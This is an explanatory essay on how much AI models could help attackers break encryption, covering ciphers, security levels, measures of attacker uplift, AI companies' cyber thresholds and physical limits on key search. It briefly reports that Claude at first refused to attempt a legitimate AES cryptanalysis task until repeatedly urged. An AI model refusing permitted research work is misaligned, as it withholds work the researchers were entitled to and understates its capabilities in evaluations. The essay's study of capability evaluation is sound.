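# How much AI could help attackers break encryption, and how to bound it

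## Encryption, attacks and security levels

Encryption turns readable data, the plaintext, into a ciphertext that looks like noise to anyone without the right key. It protects web traffic, phone messages, company files and digital money. A related technique, the digital signature, lets a computer check who produced a message or a software update. Cryptanalysis is the study of ways to defeat these schemes without the key. People have always devised the attacks, in recent decades using computers for the arithmetic. In 2026 AI models began to contribute ideas for attacks. By late November, Metz recounts in the New York Times guide *AI has not cracked encryption yet, but it is getting closer*, there was a rumour that an AI laboratory had broken RSA-2048, one of the most widely used schemes on the internet. Nobody has demonstrated such a break. To assess how much AI models could help an attacker,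 and whether that help can be bounded, we first need to define what it means to break a scheme and explain how cryptographers state the difficulty of doing so.

### Ciphers, public keys, signatures and hashes

In a symmetric cipher the same secret key locks and unlocks the data. The dominant one is AES, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) chose in 2000, after a public competition that began in 1997. NIST's *Advanced Encryption Standard (AES)* (2001) describes a block cipher: for each key, a fixed shuffle of all possible 128-bit blocks. Keys are 128, 192 or 256 bits long. The cipher arranges a block as a four-by-four grid of bytes and repeats a scrambling step, the round, 10, 12 or 14 times depending on the key length. A round replaces each byte from a fixed table, shifts the rows, mixes the columns and combines the result with a piece of material derived from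 the key. (The last round leaves out the column mixing.)

AES is fast, but both parties must already share a key. Public-key cryptography removes that requirement by giving each user two linked keys, one to publish and one to keep private. The oldest scheme still in wide use is RSA, from 1977. In a toy version, the owner of the keys multiplies the primes 3 and 11 and publishes the product, 33, with the exponent 3. To encrypt the number 4, a sender cubes it to get 64, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder, 31. To decrypt it, the owner raises 31 to a private exponent, 7, divides by 33 again and gets the remainder 4. Anyone who can factor 33 into 3 and 11 can work out the private exponent. In RSA-2048 the product has 617 decimal digits, and no one has published a practical way to factor it.

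Elliptic-curve schemes use points on a curve and a fixed rule for adding two points to get a third. Adding a point to itself x times is quick even when x is enormous, because the point can be doubled repeatedly. Recovering x from the starting point and the end point is, as far as anyone knows, very slow. So x can serve as the private key and the end point as the public key. Two people who publish their end points can also agree on a secret. Each adds the other's end point to itself x times, using their own private x, and both get the same point.

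Digital signatures reverse the roles of the keys. The owner signs with the private key, and anyone can check the signature with the public one. In practice the owner signs a hash of the document, a short string of fixed length that a hash function computes from a file of any size. NIST's *Module-Lattice-Based Key-Encapsulation Mechanism Standard* (2024) lists two properties that an approved hash function should have. Nobody should be able to find an input that produces an output fixed in advance, or two inputs that produce the same output, which is called a collision. Someone who could produce collisions at will could get a signature on a harmless contract and attach it to a harmful one.

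A web connection combines all of these. Public-key methods set it up and a symmetric cipher such as AES encrypts the data, as Business Standard explained in a guide to the RSA rumour. The browser and the site first exchange public values to agree on a shared secret. The site sends a certificate, which contains its public key signed by an authority the browser trusts. It also uses the matching private key to sign a hash of the exchange so far. Both sides use a hash function to derive their symmetric keys from the shared secret. An attacker who broke only the signature scheme could impersonate the site from then on, but could not read old traffic. An attacker who broke the key agreement could read any recorded session that relied on it.

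### What an attacker wants and what an attacker has

The most complete break is key recovery, which lets the attacker do whatever the key's owner can. Forgery is a lesser break, in which the attacker produces one valid signature on a message that the owner never signed. A still weaker break is telling ciphertext from random data, or telling which of two messages a ciphertext hides. Cryptographers insist that encryption resist even this. In toy RSA, an eavesdropper who suspects that the message is 4 can encrypt 4 with the public key, get 31, and compare it with the ciphertext. This is enough to reveal a vote or a yes-or-no order, because there are only a few possible messages to try. Practical RSA encryption therefore adds random padding to the message before encrypting it.

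Attackers also differ in what they can access. Some see only ciphertext. In a known-plaintext attack, the attacker has some matching pairs of plaintext and ciphertext, perhaps because many files begin with the same header. In a chosen-plaintext attack, the attacker picks the plaintexts and sees how they encrypt. This is always possible against a public-key scheme, since anyone can encrypt. In the model with the most access, the attacker can also submit any ciphertext except the target and see its decryption. A good scheme should prevent an attacker with this much access from achieving even the least ambitious aim.

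An attack also requires time and memory, which are generally easier to obtain than data. An attacker can rent more computers, but cannot easily make a victim encrypt a trillion chosen messages under one key. So a claim that someone has "broken" a cipher gives little information unless it includes the attack's aim, the amount and kind of data, the running time and the memory.

### Security levels

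Cryptographers summarize much of this in one number. A scheme has b bits of security if the best known attack takes about 2^b basic operations. For a cipher with no known weakness, that attack is to try every key. A 40-bit key has 2^40 possible values, about 1.1 trillion, so a machine that tests a billion keys a second can try them all in about 18 minutes. The same machine would need about 10^22 years for a 128-bit key, hundreds of billions of times the age of the universe. Each extra bit doubles the work, so an attacker who buys a million such machines can search keys only about 20 bits longer in the same time.

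For public-key schemes, the key length differs from the security level. *Recommendation for Key Management* (Barker and Barker, 2025), a draft of NIST's guidance, gives the equivalences below. ML-KEM, in the last column, is the 2024 standard for key agreement that should also resist quantum computers.

| Security level | Symmetric cipher | RSA modulus | Elliptic-curve key | ML-KEM version in the matching category |
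|---|---|---|---|---|
| 112 bits | Triple DES (no longer allowed for new encryption) | 2,048 bits | 224–255 bits | none |
| 128 bits | AES-128 | 3,072 bits | 256–383 bits | ML-KEM-512 |
| 192 bits | AES-192 | 7,680 bits | 384–511 bits | ML-KEM-768 |
| 256 bits | AES-256 | 15,360 bits | 512 bits or more | ML-KEM-1024 |

RSA keys are so long because mathematicians have found structural attacks on factoring, which exploit the way whole numbers multiply and are far faster than trial and error. For well-chosen elliptic curves, the best known attack on ordinary computers is a generic one, which would work on any scheme of the same general shape. The number of steps it takes is about the square root of the number of points on the curve, so a 256-bit curve gives 128 bits of security. The columns therefore reflect what people have discovered so far. A better factoring method would change the RSA column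 but not the AES column.

A system is only as strong as its weakest part. If two parties use ML-KEM-512 to agree on a 256-bit AES key, Barker and Barker rate the result at no more than 128 bits of security. Earlier editions of the guidance defined a security level as a single number s, meaning that an attack takes 2^s "operations of some kind". In the draft, they question this practice because of advances in attacks on factoring and discrete logarithms and the prospect of quantum computers. Newer schemes instead get a category from 1 to 5. Breaking a scheme in a given category should take at least the resources needed to search for an AES key of a certain length, or to find a collision in a hash function of a certain size.

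### The problems underneath

Public-key security depends on hardness assumptions, which are unproved beliefs that certain mathematical problems have no efficient solution. RSA is secure only if factoring is hard. Elliptic-curve schemes are secure only if the discrete logarithm problem, the task of recovering x described above, is hard. An older family of schemes uses the same problem with powers of ordinary numbers. Decades of failed attempts to solve these problems support the assumptions, but a proof is far off. A proposed factorisation is quick to check, so a proof that factoring has no efficient solution would also settle P versus NP, the open question of whether every problem with quickly checkable answers is also quick to solve. A large enough quantum computer would solve both factoring and discrete logarithms, so in 2016 NIST invited designs for post-quantum cryptography, schemes that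 run on ordinary computers and should withstand quantum ones.

The winning designs for most purposes rely on lattices, through a problem called learning with errors (LWE). Regev's survey *The Learning with Errors Problem*, from about 2010, introduces it with a list of equations in four unknowns. The first three are below. All arithmetic is modulo 17, meaning that only the remainder after division by 17 counts.

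14s₁ + 15s₂ + 5s₃ + 2s₄ ≈ 8
13s₁ + 14s₂ + 14s₃ + 6s₄ ≈ 16
6s₁ + 10s₂ + 13s₃ + s₄ ≈ 3

The task is to find the unknowns, given that each right-hand side may be off by one in either direction. The answer is (0, 13, 9, 11). Substituting it into the first equation gives 262, which is 7 modulo 17, one less than the stated 8. In the second equation, the true value is 0 and the stated value is 16, which is one below 0 modulo 17. The third equation is exact.

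Without the errors, the equations could be solved by adding and subtracting multiples of them until only one unknown was left. But each step also adds and multiplies the errors. With a few hundred unknowns, the accumulated error soon covers the whole range of possible remainders, and the final equation carries almost no information. The best methods Regev reported take time exponential in the number of unknowns.

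A lattice is a regular grid of points in many dimensions, made up of all whole-number combinations of a set of starting vectors. Solving an LWE puzzle amounts to taking a point near the grid and finding which grid point it was before the errors moved it. In two dimensions the answer is visible by eye, but nobody knows how to find it efficiently in several hundred.

In *On Lattices, Learning with Errors, Random Linear Codes, and Cryptography*, the current edition of a 2005 paper, Regev (2024) proved that an efficient method for solving LWE, with enough noise in the equations, would yield an efficient quantum algorithm for approximating certain short-vector problems in every lattice, including the hardest. This is reassuring, because it means that random LWE puzzles are hard if those problems are hard for quantum computers in even some lattices. The proof does not show that the lattice problems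 are hard. Regev's only evidence that they are hard for quantum computers was that no one had found a quantum algorithm that beat the ordinary ones; "if forced to make a guess", he would say they are hard. The theorem is also asymptotic, meaning that it describes how difficulty grows with the size of the problem but gives no direct figure for the sizes in use.

A plain LWE scheme with n unknowns needs at least n equations, and so about n² coefficients, which *Post-Quantum Security* (2024) counts as unacceptable for several kinds of application. The remedy is to generate the other rows of coefficients from the first. Each new row moves the numbers one place to the left, and the number that drops off the end returns on the right with its sign reversed. If the first row is (14, 15, 5, 2), the next is (15, 5, 2, −14), then (5, 2, −14, −15). Four numbers therefore determine all sixteen coefficients,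 and with a thousand unknowns, a thousand numbers determine a million. The regular pattern also allows much faster arithmetic. A grid of points with this extra symmetry is called a structured lattice. ML-KEM and the signature scheme ML-DSA use a compromise in which blocks of 256 coefficients follow the pattern but the blocks are independent.

An old worry is that the symmetry also helps attackers. Regev's survey reported no known way to exploit it, but raised the possibility that the structured problems are easier than the general ones. The FrodoKEM scheme avoids the structure but needs larger keys. Microsoft's post *FrodoKEM* presents it as the conservative choice and notes that the international standards body ISO is working on standards for both it and ML-KEM. According to *FPGA-Optimized FrodoKEM Implementation* (2025), NIST passed over FrodoKEM because ML-KEM is more efficient, while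 BSI, the German government's information security office, recommends it. The worry is no longer purely hypothetical, since Anthropic announced on 30 November 2026 that its AI had helped find a theoretical quantum attack on variants of ML-KEM and ML-DSA that nobody deploys.

### Practice targets and stored traffic

Much published cryptanalysis targets weakened ciphers that no one uses, because attacking full AES directly would almost certainly produce nothing to report. Researchers instead attack reduced-round versions, which repeat the scrambling step fewer times. If the best attack faster than trying every key breaks seven rounds of a ten-round cipher, the remaining three rounds are the safety margin. A later attack that breaks eight rounds shows how quickly that margin is shrinking. Such a result can matter a good deal to the cipher's designers even though it doesn't endanger anyone's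 data.

Candidate schemes serve a similar purpose. NIST received 82 submissions after its 2016 call and took three rounds of evaluation to select the first four, during which outsiders could attack any of the submissions. A flaw found at that stage is a setback only for the designers, whereas the same flaw found ten years later would mean replacing software and hardware around the world. Metz names HAWK, a candidate signature scheme, alongside reduced-round AES as a target of AI-assisted attacks in July 2026. HAWK was still under evaluation, so the attack did not affect working systems.

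For encryption, though, even a late discovery can expose old data, because an attacker can copy ciphertext now and keep it until there is a way to decrypt it. This is called "store now, decrypt later" or, in Business Standard, "harvest now, decrypt later". People usually worry about a future quantum computer, but a new mathematical attack would work just as well. A medical record that must stay private for forty years needs a scheme that will stay secure for that long. Signatures are less exposed, because a forger generally has to produce the forgery while people still rely on the key.

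NIST re-evaluates AES and ML-KEM every five years, and commits to doing so sooner if someone finds a serious weakness. Security levels are therefore provisional. The 128 bits of AES-128 and the 112 bits of RSA-2048 are based on the best known attacks, after decades in which human specialists did nearly all the searching. These figures could fall if AI helps find better attacks.

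## What counts as uplift to an attacker

A discovery can lower a scheme's security level without helping anyone read a message. Whether it helps depends on the attacker (their skills, staff and access to data), the target (the scheme, its parameters, which keys the attacker wants, and an aim such as key recovery) and the budget of money and time. Uplift is the difference AI makes to what a given attacker can achieve. For a fixed attacker, target and budget, it equals p₁ − p₀, where p₁ is the probability that the attacker succeeds using AI and p₀ is the probability without it.

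Another approach is to fix the result and compare its cost with and without AI. The two measures can give different answers. Suppose AI cuts the cost of recovering a key from $10 billion to $100 million. An attacker with $1 million gets no uplift from this hundredfold saving because they can't afford either price, while an attacker with $200 million goes from almost no chance of recovering the key to a good chance.

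### Choosing the baseline

An attacker without AI still has computers, published papers and ordinary software, so uplift has to be measured against what they could do with those. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar comparison for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks. Non-experts planned attacks, some with a model and some with only a search engine, and specialists graded the plans without knowing which were which. The model's instructions sometimes reached an expert standard, but the comparison confirmed material uplift only for radiological attacks. A tester who looked only at the model's answers could easily have reported uplift in other domains too.

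The baseline also needs a date. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks* (2025) starts from negligible or no use of AI. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on dangerous capabilities, compares novices seeking known biological or chemical weapons with people who have unlimited access to the tools of 2021. One could also compare a new model with its predecessor. If an attacker has a 1% chance of success without AI, 8% with last year's models and 10% with the newest, AI as a whole gives 9 percentage points of uplift, but the newest model adds only 2. A company needs the smaller figure to decide whether to release that model, but the larger one is relevant to how far AI weakens encryption. The larger figure will probably become harder to measure, since cryptanalysts who work without AI are likely to become rare.

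### Four costs

An attack on N targets has four costs:

total = finding + building + checking + N × running

An attacker has to find an attack, build it into working code, check that it works, and run it. The attacker does the first three steps once but repeats the last for each target. AI can reduce the resources needed for each step separately. It can suggest ideas, write the code, look for errors in the argument, or make the finished program faster. A better attack also takes fewer resources to run, in which case the attacker puts more into finding it to save on every target. If several attacks would work, a sensible attacker picks the one that needs the fewest resources in total.

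Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that the company's model Claude Mythos Preview took a week to find a faster attack on seven-round AES. Two researchers who were not experts in cryptography then needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct. The model's work cost about $100,000 at the prices Anthropic charges for access, excluding the researchers' time. The attack is impractical to run because it needs 2^105 chosen plaintexts, which would take about 10^15 years to encrypt at a billion a second.

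Checking the attack took a lot of resources, partly because no one can run it. If an attack takes an hour, whoever found it can pick a random key and see whether the attack recovers it. Anthropic could do this for an attack on 13 of the 24 rounds of LEA, a cipher for small devices, and was much more confident in that result.

An invented cipher for satellite phones shows how the terms interact. Finding an attack costs $20 million, building it costs $500,000 and checking it costs $300,000. Running it costs $2,000 per phone. One intelligence agency wants to break into 50 phones, and another wants to break into a million.

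| | 50 phones | 1,000,000 phones |
|---|---|---|
| Finding, building and checking | $20.8 million | $20.8 million |
| Running | $0.1 million | $2,000 million |
| Total without AI | $20.9 million | $2,020.8 million |
| Total if AI makes finding ten times cheaper | $2.9 million | $2,002.8 million |
| Total if AI makes running ten times cheaper | $20.81 million | $220.8 million |

For the agency with 50 targets, cheaper finding cuts the total cost by 86%, while cheaper running cuts it by less than 0.5%. For the agency with a million targets, cheaper finding saves less than 1% and cheaper running saves 89%. Finding and running cost the same at 10,000 phones, and above that number cheaper running saves more.

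The costs that AI doesn't reduce limit the total saving. Even if finding became free, the agency with 50 targets would still pay $900,000 for everything else, so cheaper finding could cut its bill by at most a factor of about 23. This limit applies only to this attack, since a different one might be cheaper at every step.

Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, reason similarly about cyberattacks in general. They look for bottlenecks, the stages where attackers get stuck, and ask how much AI could reduce the time, labour and knowledge each stage requires, and how much easier it could make repeating that stage on more targets. Using AI to speed up a stage that was already easy makes little difference.

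The $20 million for finding an attack is an expected value, because most searches fail. If each serious attempt costs $2 million and one in ten succeeds, the attacker should expect to spend $20 million per success. AI could make attempts cheaper or make more of them succeed. Anthropic's $100,000 is the cost of a successful search, so the average cost per discovery is higher if other searches found nothing. Once someone publishes an attack, later attackers spend almost nothing on finding it.

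### Experts and novices

*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* reports a human trial by the research organisation RAND. Among participants who completed a hacking challenge, novices were 2.2 times faster with AI than without it, and technical participants were 1.4 times faster. These differences were not statistically significant, and they leave out everyone who failed. A RAND follow-up, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), notes that participants in the earlier trial almost never solved the harder challenges, even with AI. It also finds that the AI available by April 2026 put offensive cyber capabilities within reach of far more people than the models of 2025 had, including people without special expertise. A measurement of novice uplift can therefore go out of date within a year.

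In cryptanalysis, AI helps novices most when an attack is public but hard to implement, because it can do the implementation for them. Experts can often implement an attack themselves, so they gain more from help finding new ones. Uplift to experts seems more important than uplift to novices, because the most serious worry about encryption is a practical break that nobody has found yet. However, the distinction between novices and experts is becoming less sharp. The person who directed Anthropic's attack on the signature candidate HAWK had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert in lattices, and mostly gave advice on project management. Expertise may remain most valuable for checking results, judging by the month it took to check the AES result.

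### Sooner, or at all

Rodriguez and colleagues distinguish capability uplift, which lets more people launch sophisticated attacks, from throughput uplift, which makes attacks faster and more numerous. Cryptanalysis also requires distinguishing between reaching a known or expected result sooner and reaching one that nobody would otherwise have reached. Defenders lose time if AI only brings a discovery forward, but if people would never have made the discovery, they lose a scheme that would have stayed secure in practice for as long as anyone used it.

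It is hard to tell which of these has happened, since nobody can observe the same years without AI. The best evidence is how long experts had already searched. HAWK had survived two years of expert review, which suggests that people were not about to find the attack, though two years is short for cryptography. The attack on seven-round AES extends a long line of human papers that use the same technique, so it is easier to believe that people would have found it eventually.

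### Attackers and defenders

The same capabilities also help the people who design and maintain encryption. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls the present a "defender's window", in which AI gives defenders an advantage that may be temporary. That argument is about cybersecurity generally, where defenders can often patch the flaws they find. Encryption is harder to repair, because replacing a widely used scheme takes years and doesn't protect stored ciphertext. AI therefore helps defenders most when they use it before they deploy a scheme.

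Anyone calculating the attacker's uplift should specify whether the defender also has AI. If designers use AI to remove a flaw that attackers would later have found on their own, p₁ can be lower than p₀, which makes the attacker's uplift negative.

### Estimates and bounds

An estimate is a best guess at the uplift, such as RAND's 2.2. A lower bound is a figure the uplift cannot be below, and an upper bound is one it cannot exceed. One demonstrated attack gives only a lower bound on what an attacker with AI can do, because the same model might find a better attack with more time or different instructions, and somebody else may secretly have one already.

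A single test can understate what a model can do. In Anthropic's work on AES, Claude at first would not attempt the problem, on the grounds that nobody could improve on the existing attacks. It found a new attack only after a researcher had repeatedly told it to look for original ideas, so a tester who stopped after the first runs would have reported no ability at all. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out how the company meets its legal obligations, treats a one-time test of a model's capabilities as a lower bound.

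To put a lower bound on uplift, we also need to know something about the baseline, which is how often the attacker would succeed without AI. Suppose a demonstration shows that an attacker with AI succeeds at least 60% of the time. If the same attacker would succeed at most 10% of the time without AI, the uplift is at least 50 percentage points. If we know nothing about the baseline, the uplift could be zero, because the attacker might have done just as well without AI.

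The baseline matters less for an upper bound. Since p₀ cannot be negative, the uplift cannot exceed p₁, so showing that p₁ is small is enough. But this requires excluding every attack the attacker has the resources to carry out, including those nobody has thought of, and a model's failure to find an attack does not exclude them. OpenAI still says that some evaluations can help rule out that a model has crossed a threshold, which requires an upper bound. The company tries to allow for what these evaluations miss by using safety margins, and has treated models as over the threshold when it could not rule this out.

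### Three hard cases

If AI finds an attack in 2027 that people would have found in 2029 anyway, the uplift depends on the attacker's deadline. With a deadline at the end of 2028, the uplift is complete, because the attacker succeeds only with AI. With a deadline in 2030, it is zero. An attacker who has stored encrypted traffic will read it in either case, but two years sooner with AI. That matters for secrets that lose their value in the meantime, such as a negotiating position, and for signatures, because the attacker gets two extra years to forge them. A claim about uplift should therefore include a deadline or the number of years gained.

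If researchers find and publish an attack before anyone deploys the scheme, as happened with HAWK, attackers gain nothing from it directly. They may even be worse off, if the flaw would otherwise have survived into use. But the discovery is evidence of what the model can do, and someone else could use the same model to attack a deployed scheme and keep the result secret.

An attack that only a state can afford gives no uplift to a criminal group. If it cost $1 billion per key, even a state would use it on very few keys, and would choose ones that give broad access, such as a key that signs software updates for millions of devices. If computing costs halved every two years, the price would fall to about $1 million in twenty years, and more attackers could afford it. The AES attack that needs 2^105 plaintexts gives no attacker any uplift, because even a state can't run it.

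### How AI companies define cyber uplift

The Frontier Model Forum's *Implementing Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* collects the cyber thresholds of the leading AI companies in this industry body. Most concern the ability to substantially help people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks, or to carry out attacks from start to finish without human help. Amazon's threshold comes close to the definition of uplift above. It specifies an attacker (someone with an undergraduate-level understanding of offensive cyber operations), a baseline (publicly available research and tools) and a result (finding and exploiting new, high-value vulnerabilities). Other companies use words such as "significant" or "meaningful", and the Forum acknowledges that developers have to judge for themselves what these mean.

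None of the thresholds the Forum lists mentions cryptanalysis. The Forum mentions breaking encryption algorithms only as one of the skills that hacking exercises test. The thresholds also focus mostly on attackers with little skill, whereas a new attack on a major cipher would be most useful to experts with large budgets. Microsoft's Critical level is an exception, since it includes help that lets a well-resourced expert attack hardened targets in novel ways.

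OpenAI has a broader test for deciding which dangers to track. The outcome must be impossible with existing tools at the same scale, for the same attacker or at the same cost. That test would cover a new cryptanalytic attack, but the company's cyber thresholds are narrower. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) restates the highest one, Critical. A model reaches it if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or devise and execute novel attacks on hardened targets from a high-level goal.

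OpenAI was rewriting its framework in August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It has given its Critical rating to GPT-6 Cyber, a model built to find and exploit security flaws. The results listed in NDTV's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber With 'Critical' Cybersecurity Rating* are flaws in Firefox and Linux, so the rating is little evidence of how well the model can attack ciphers. A model that could turn a new break of a deployed cipher into a working attack would arguably meet the Critical definition. Finding a purely theoretical weakness in AES would not be enough, even though cryptographers would consider it a major discovery.

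## Limits on exhaustive search and other generic attacks

An upper bound on uplift requires ruling out every undiscovered attack, which no one can do for most schemes. But in a few situations, a proof or a law of physics limits every attacker, however clever. Each of these limits depends on an assumption about the key, the hardware or the kind of attack.

### The one-time pad

The one-time pad is secure even against an attacker with unlimited computing power. The two parties share a random key as long as the message. The sender turns each letter of the message into a number from 0 to 25, adds the matching key letter and keeps the remainder after division by 26. With the key YVIG, the message SELL becomes QZTR. But the key JLIO turns HOLD into QZTR as well, and every other four-letter message also has exactly one key that produces QZTR. An attacker who tries all 456,976 keys therefore gets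 every possible four-letter string, with nothing to mark the right one.

Claude Shannon, a mathematician at Bell Labs, made this argument precise in 1949. Since every key is equally likely, QZTR is equally likely whichever message the sender chose. An eavesdropper who thought there was a 70% chance of SELL before seeing QZTR should therefore still think so afterwards, and in general P(message | ciphertext) = P(message). This holds however much computing power the eavesdropper has, so AI gives no uplift to someone who has only the ciphertext.

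For this to hold, the key must be uniformly random, secret, at least as long as the message, and used only once. Shannon also showed that a shorter key is not enough. If there are fewer keys than messages, an attacker who decrypts with every key will find that some messages never appear, and can rule them out. Reusing a key is worse, because subtracting one ciphertext from the other removes the key and leaves the difference between the two messages, which is often enough to work out both. American codebreakers read some Soviet cables of the 1940s because the Soviets had duplicated pages of their pads. AI could help an attacker exploit mistakes like these. The pad also doesn't prevent tampering. Someone who knows the message is SELL can turn it into HOLD by adding the right difference to the ciphertext.

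The pad is rarely practical, because the parties must first share a key as long as all the data they will send. Nearly all systems use short keys instead. With a short key, the ciphertext determines the message. For example, if about twenty characters of English are encrypted under a 128-bit key, probably only one key decrypts them to readable text. An attacker who could try every key would therefore recover the message, so security depends on how much computation that would take.

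### The energy needed to try every key

The physicist Rolf Landauer argued in 1961 that erasing information requires a minimum amount of energy. A memory cell that holds an unknown bit could be in either of two states, and erasure leaves it in one. This lowers the cell's entropy, and because total entropy cannot decrease under the second law of thermodynamics, the cell must release heat to its surroundings. The minimum is kT ln 2 per bit, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. At 300 K, roughly room temperature, this is about 2.9 × 10^-21 joules.

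A search that erases just one bit for each key it tries would need at least 9.8 × 10^17 joules, or about 270 terawatt-hours, to cover all 2^128 keys. On average the search ends halfway through, which halves the energy needed. The full amount is less than 1% of the electricity the world generates in a year and would cost about $14 billion at 5 cents per kilowatt-hour. A rich state could pay that, so the minimum energy requirement alone does not protect 128-bit keys. For 256-bit keys, the minimum is about 3 × 10^56 joules, nearly three trillion times what the Sun will emit in its lifetime. Cooling the computer from room temperature to 3 K, close to the temperature of deep space, would reduce this only a hundredfold.

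Real hardware uses far more energy than the theoretical minimum. Nobody sells machines for searching AES keys, but Bitcoin miners do a similar job, repeatedly computing a hash on chips designed only for that. Bitmain rates its Antminer S23 Hydro, among the most efficient miners of 2026, at 9.5 joules per trillion hashes, or 9.5 × 10^-12 joules per hash. That is 3.3 billion times the minimum energy needed to erase one bit. Testing an AES key might take a few times more or less energy than computing a hash, but the difference hardly matters on the scale of the figures below.

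| Key length | Floor at 300 K, one erasure per key | At 9.5 × 10^-12 joules per key |
|---|---|---|
| 80 bits | 1 watt-hour | 3.2 gigawatt-hours |
| 112 bits | 4.1 gigawatt-hours | 14 million TWh (about 440 years of world electricity) |
| 128 bits | 270 TWh | 900 billion TWh (about 29 million years of world electricity) |
| 192 bits | 1.8 × 10^37 joules (about 1,500 years of the Sun's output) | 6 × 10^46 joules |
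| 256 bits | 3.3 × 10^56 joules | 1.1 × 10^66 joules |

An attacker with 1 TWh of electricity, which costs $50 million at $0.05 per kWh, could test about 2^88 keys. Against AES-128, that gives about a one in 900 billion chance of success. AI could help design more efficient chips, but even a machine that reached the energy floor would be only about 3.3 billion (2^32) times as efficient. It would extend the search to about 2^120 keys and raise the chance of success to roughly 0.4%.

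Landauer's limit applies only to erasing information, so a computer that erased nothing could avoid it. In 1973 Charles Bennett of IBM showed that a computer can do any calculation this way, by keeping its intermediate results and then running backwards to undo them. A reversible key search would test a key, note whether it fitted, undo the test and move on. In principle, the attacker could make the energy used per key as small as they liked by running the machine slowly enough. No one has built a reversible computer that could compete with ordinary chips at this. Even so, a billion machines that each tested 10^18 keys a second would take more than 10^42 years to try all 2^256 keys.

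### Attacks that treat the scheme as a black box

These figures assume that the attacker tries keys one at a time. Whether there is a faster way depends on what the attacker can use. Suppose the attacker can only test keys, and exactly one of N equally likely keys is correct. Each failed guess rules out only that key, so the chance of having found the correct one after q guesses is q/N, whatever order the attacker tries them in. *Limits on Efficient Computation in the Physical World*, a 2004 thesis by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, likewise states that searching 2^n possibilities on an ordinary computer takes on the order of 2^n queries. An AI model cannot improve on this by guessing more cleverly, but it could if the keys were passwords that people had chosen, because these are not equally likely.

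With Grover's algorithm (1996), a quantum computer can search N keys in about √N steps, so 2^128 keys take about 2^64 steps, although steps on a real quantum machine are slow and expensive. *Strengths and Weaknesses of Quantum Computing* (Bennett, Bernstein and colleagues, 1996) proved that any quantum algorithm that treats the problem as a black box needs on the order of √N steps or more.

Their proof uses the fact that a quantum computer can query the box about many keys at once, but only with a certain weight on each key, and the squares of the weights add up to 1. *NP-complete Problems and Physical Reality*, also by Aaronson, recounts the proof, which first runs the algorithm on a box that accepts no keys. Over T queries the squared weights add up to T, so at least one of the N keys gets a total squared weight of at most T/N. The proof then changes the box so that it accepts that key.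 This changes each query's effect on the machine's state only in proportion to the weight on that key, and T weights whose squares add up to at most T/N have a sum of at most T/√N. If T/√N is much less than 1, the machine ends in almost the same state as before, so the algorithm can't reliably detect the change. Finding the key therefore takes around √N queries or more.

Collisions in a hash function are easier to find than keys, because any two inputs with the same hash form a collision. An attacker who hashes q inputs has about q²/2 pairs to compare. If the hash behaves like a random function with n-bit outputs, each pair matches with probability 1/2^n, so the attacker needs about 2^(n/2) inputs. A 256-bit hash therefore gives at most 128 bits of security against collisions.

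A similar count of pairs explains the security level of elliptic curves. In *Lower Bounds for Discrete Logarithms and Related Problems*, Shoup considered algorithms that can add and subtract points and test whether two are equal, but otherwise treat each point as a meaningless label. He proved that such an algorithm needs on the order of √p operations to find the private key x, where p is the largest prime dividing the number of points. Every point the attacker can compute is a known multiple a of the starting point plus a known multiple b of the public key, so it corresponds to the expression a + bx. The attacker learns about x only by comparing two of these expressions. If the points are equal, the attacker can solve for x, and if they differ, at most one value of x is ruled out. After m operations there are about m²/2 pairs, so the chance of success is about m²/(2p). On a 256-bit curve,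 2^100 operations would succeed with a probability of about 2^-57.

Known methods reach Shoup's bound, so AI could improve generic attacks on ordinary computers only by reducing memory use or constant factors. The bound does not apply to quantum computers. Shor's algorithm also treats the points as labels, but it can work on many of them at once and needs far fewer than √p operations.

### Why the theorems do not cover real ciphers

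A newspaper cryptogram, in which each letter stands for another, has 26! (about 2^88) possible keys. Searching them all would take roughly a terawatt-hour on the mining hardware above. People solve these puzzles by hand by counting letters, since the most common symbol probably stands for E. The theorem about exhaustive search is still true, but it doesn't apply to attacks that use such patterns.

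The same thing has happened to serious schemes. In the late 1990s mathematicians found a very fast way to compute discrete logarithms on anomalous elliptic curves, where the number of points equals the size of the underlying number system. Shoup's theorem applies to those curves too, but the attack uses the coordinates of the points, which a generic algorithm ignores. Older discrete-logarithm schemes have a similar weakness. Their elements are whole numbers, many of which split into small primes, and an attacker can combine the factorisations, so their keys must be about as long as RSA keys.

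Bounding every attack on a real cipher would require a proof that covers algorithms using any feature of its design. No cipher with short keys has such a proof, for a reason related to P versus NP. An attacker can quickly check a proposed key by encrypting a known plaintext with it and comparing the result with the known ciphertext. If P = NP, the attacker could also efficiently answer questions such as "Is there a key beginning with 0 that fits?" and so find the key one bit at a time, using 128 questions for a 128-bit key. More generally, if P = NP, anyone can efficiently invert any function that is efficient to compute (Andrews, 2011, *Impagliazzo's Five Worlds*). So, as with factoring, a proof that no efficient attack exists on a cipher that can be scaled up to any key length would also prove that P ≠ NP.

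P = NP might still make little practical difference, because "efficient" here means only that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input length. If that power were 20, an attack on a 128-bit key would take about 128^20 = 2^140 steps, more than the 2^128 needed to try every key. *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets too dangerous* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) quotes the former NIST cryptographer Nicky Mouha, who expects that if P = NP, almost all cryptography would be "theoretically breakable, though not necessarily broken in practice". *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test* (Knodel, 2026) likewise argues that the consequences would depend on how efficiently the problems could be solved.

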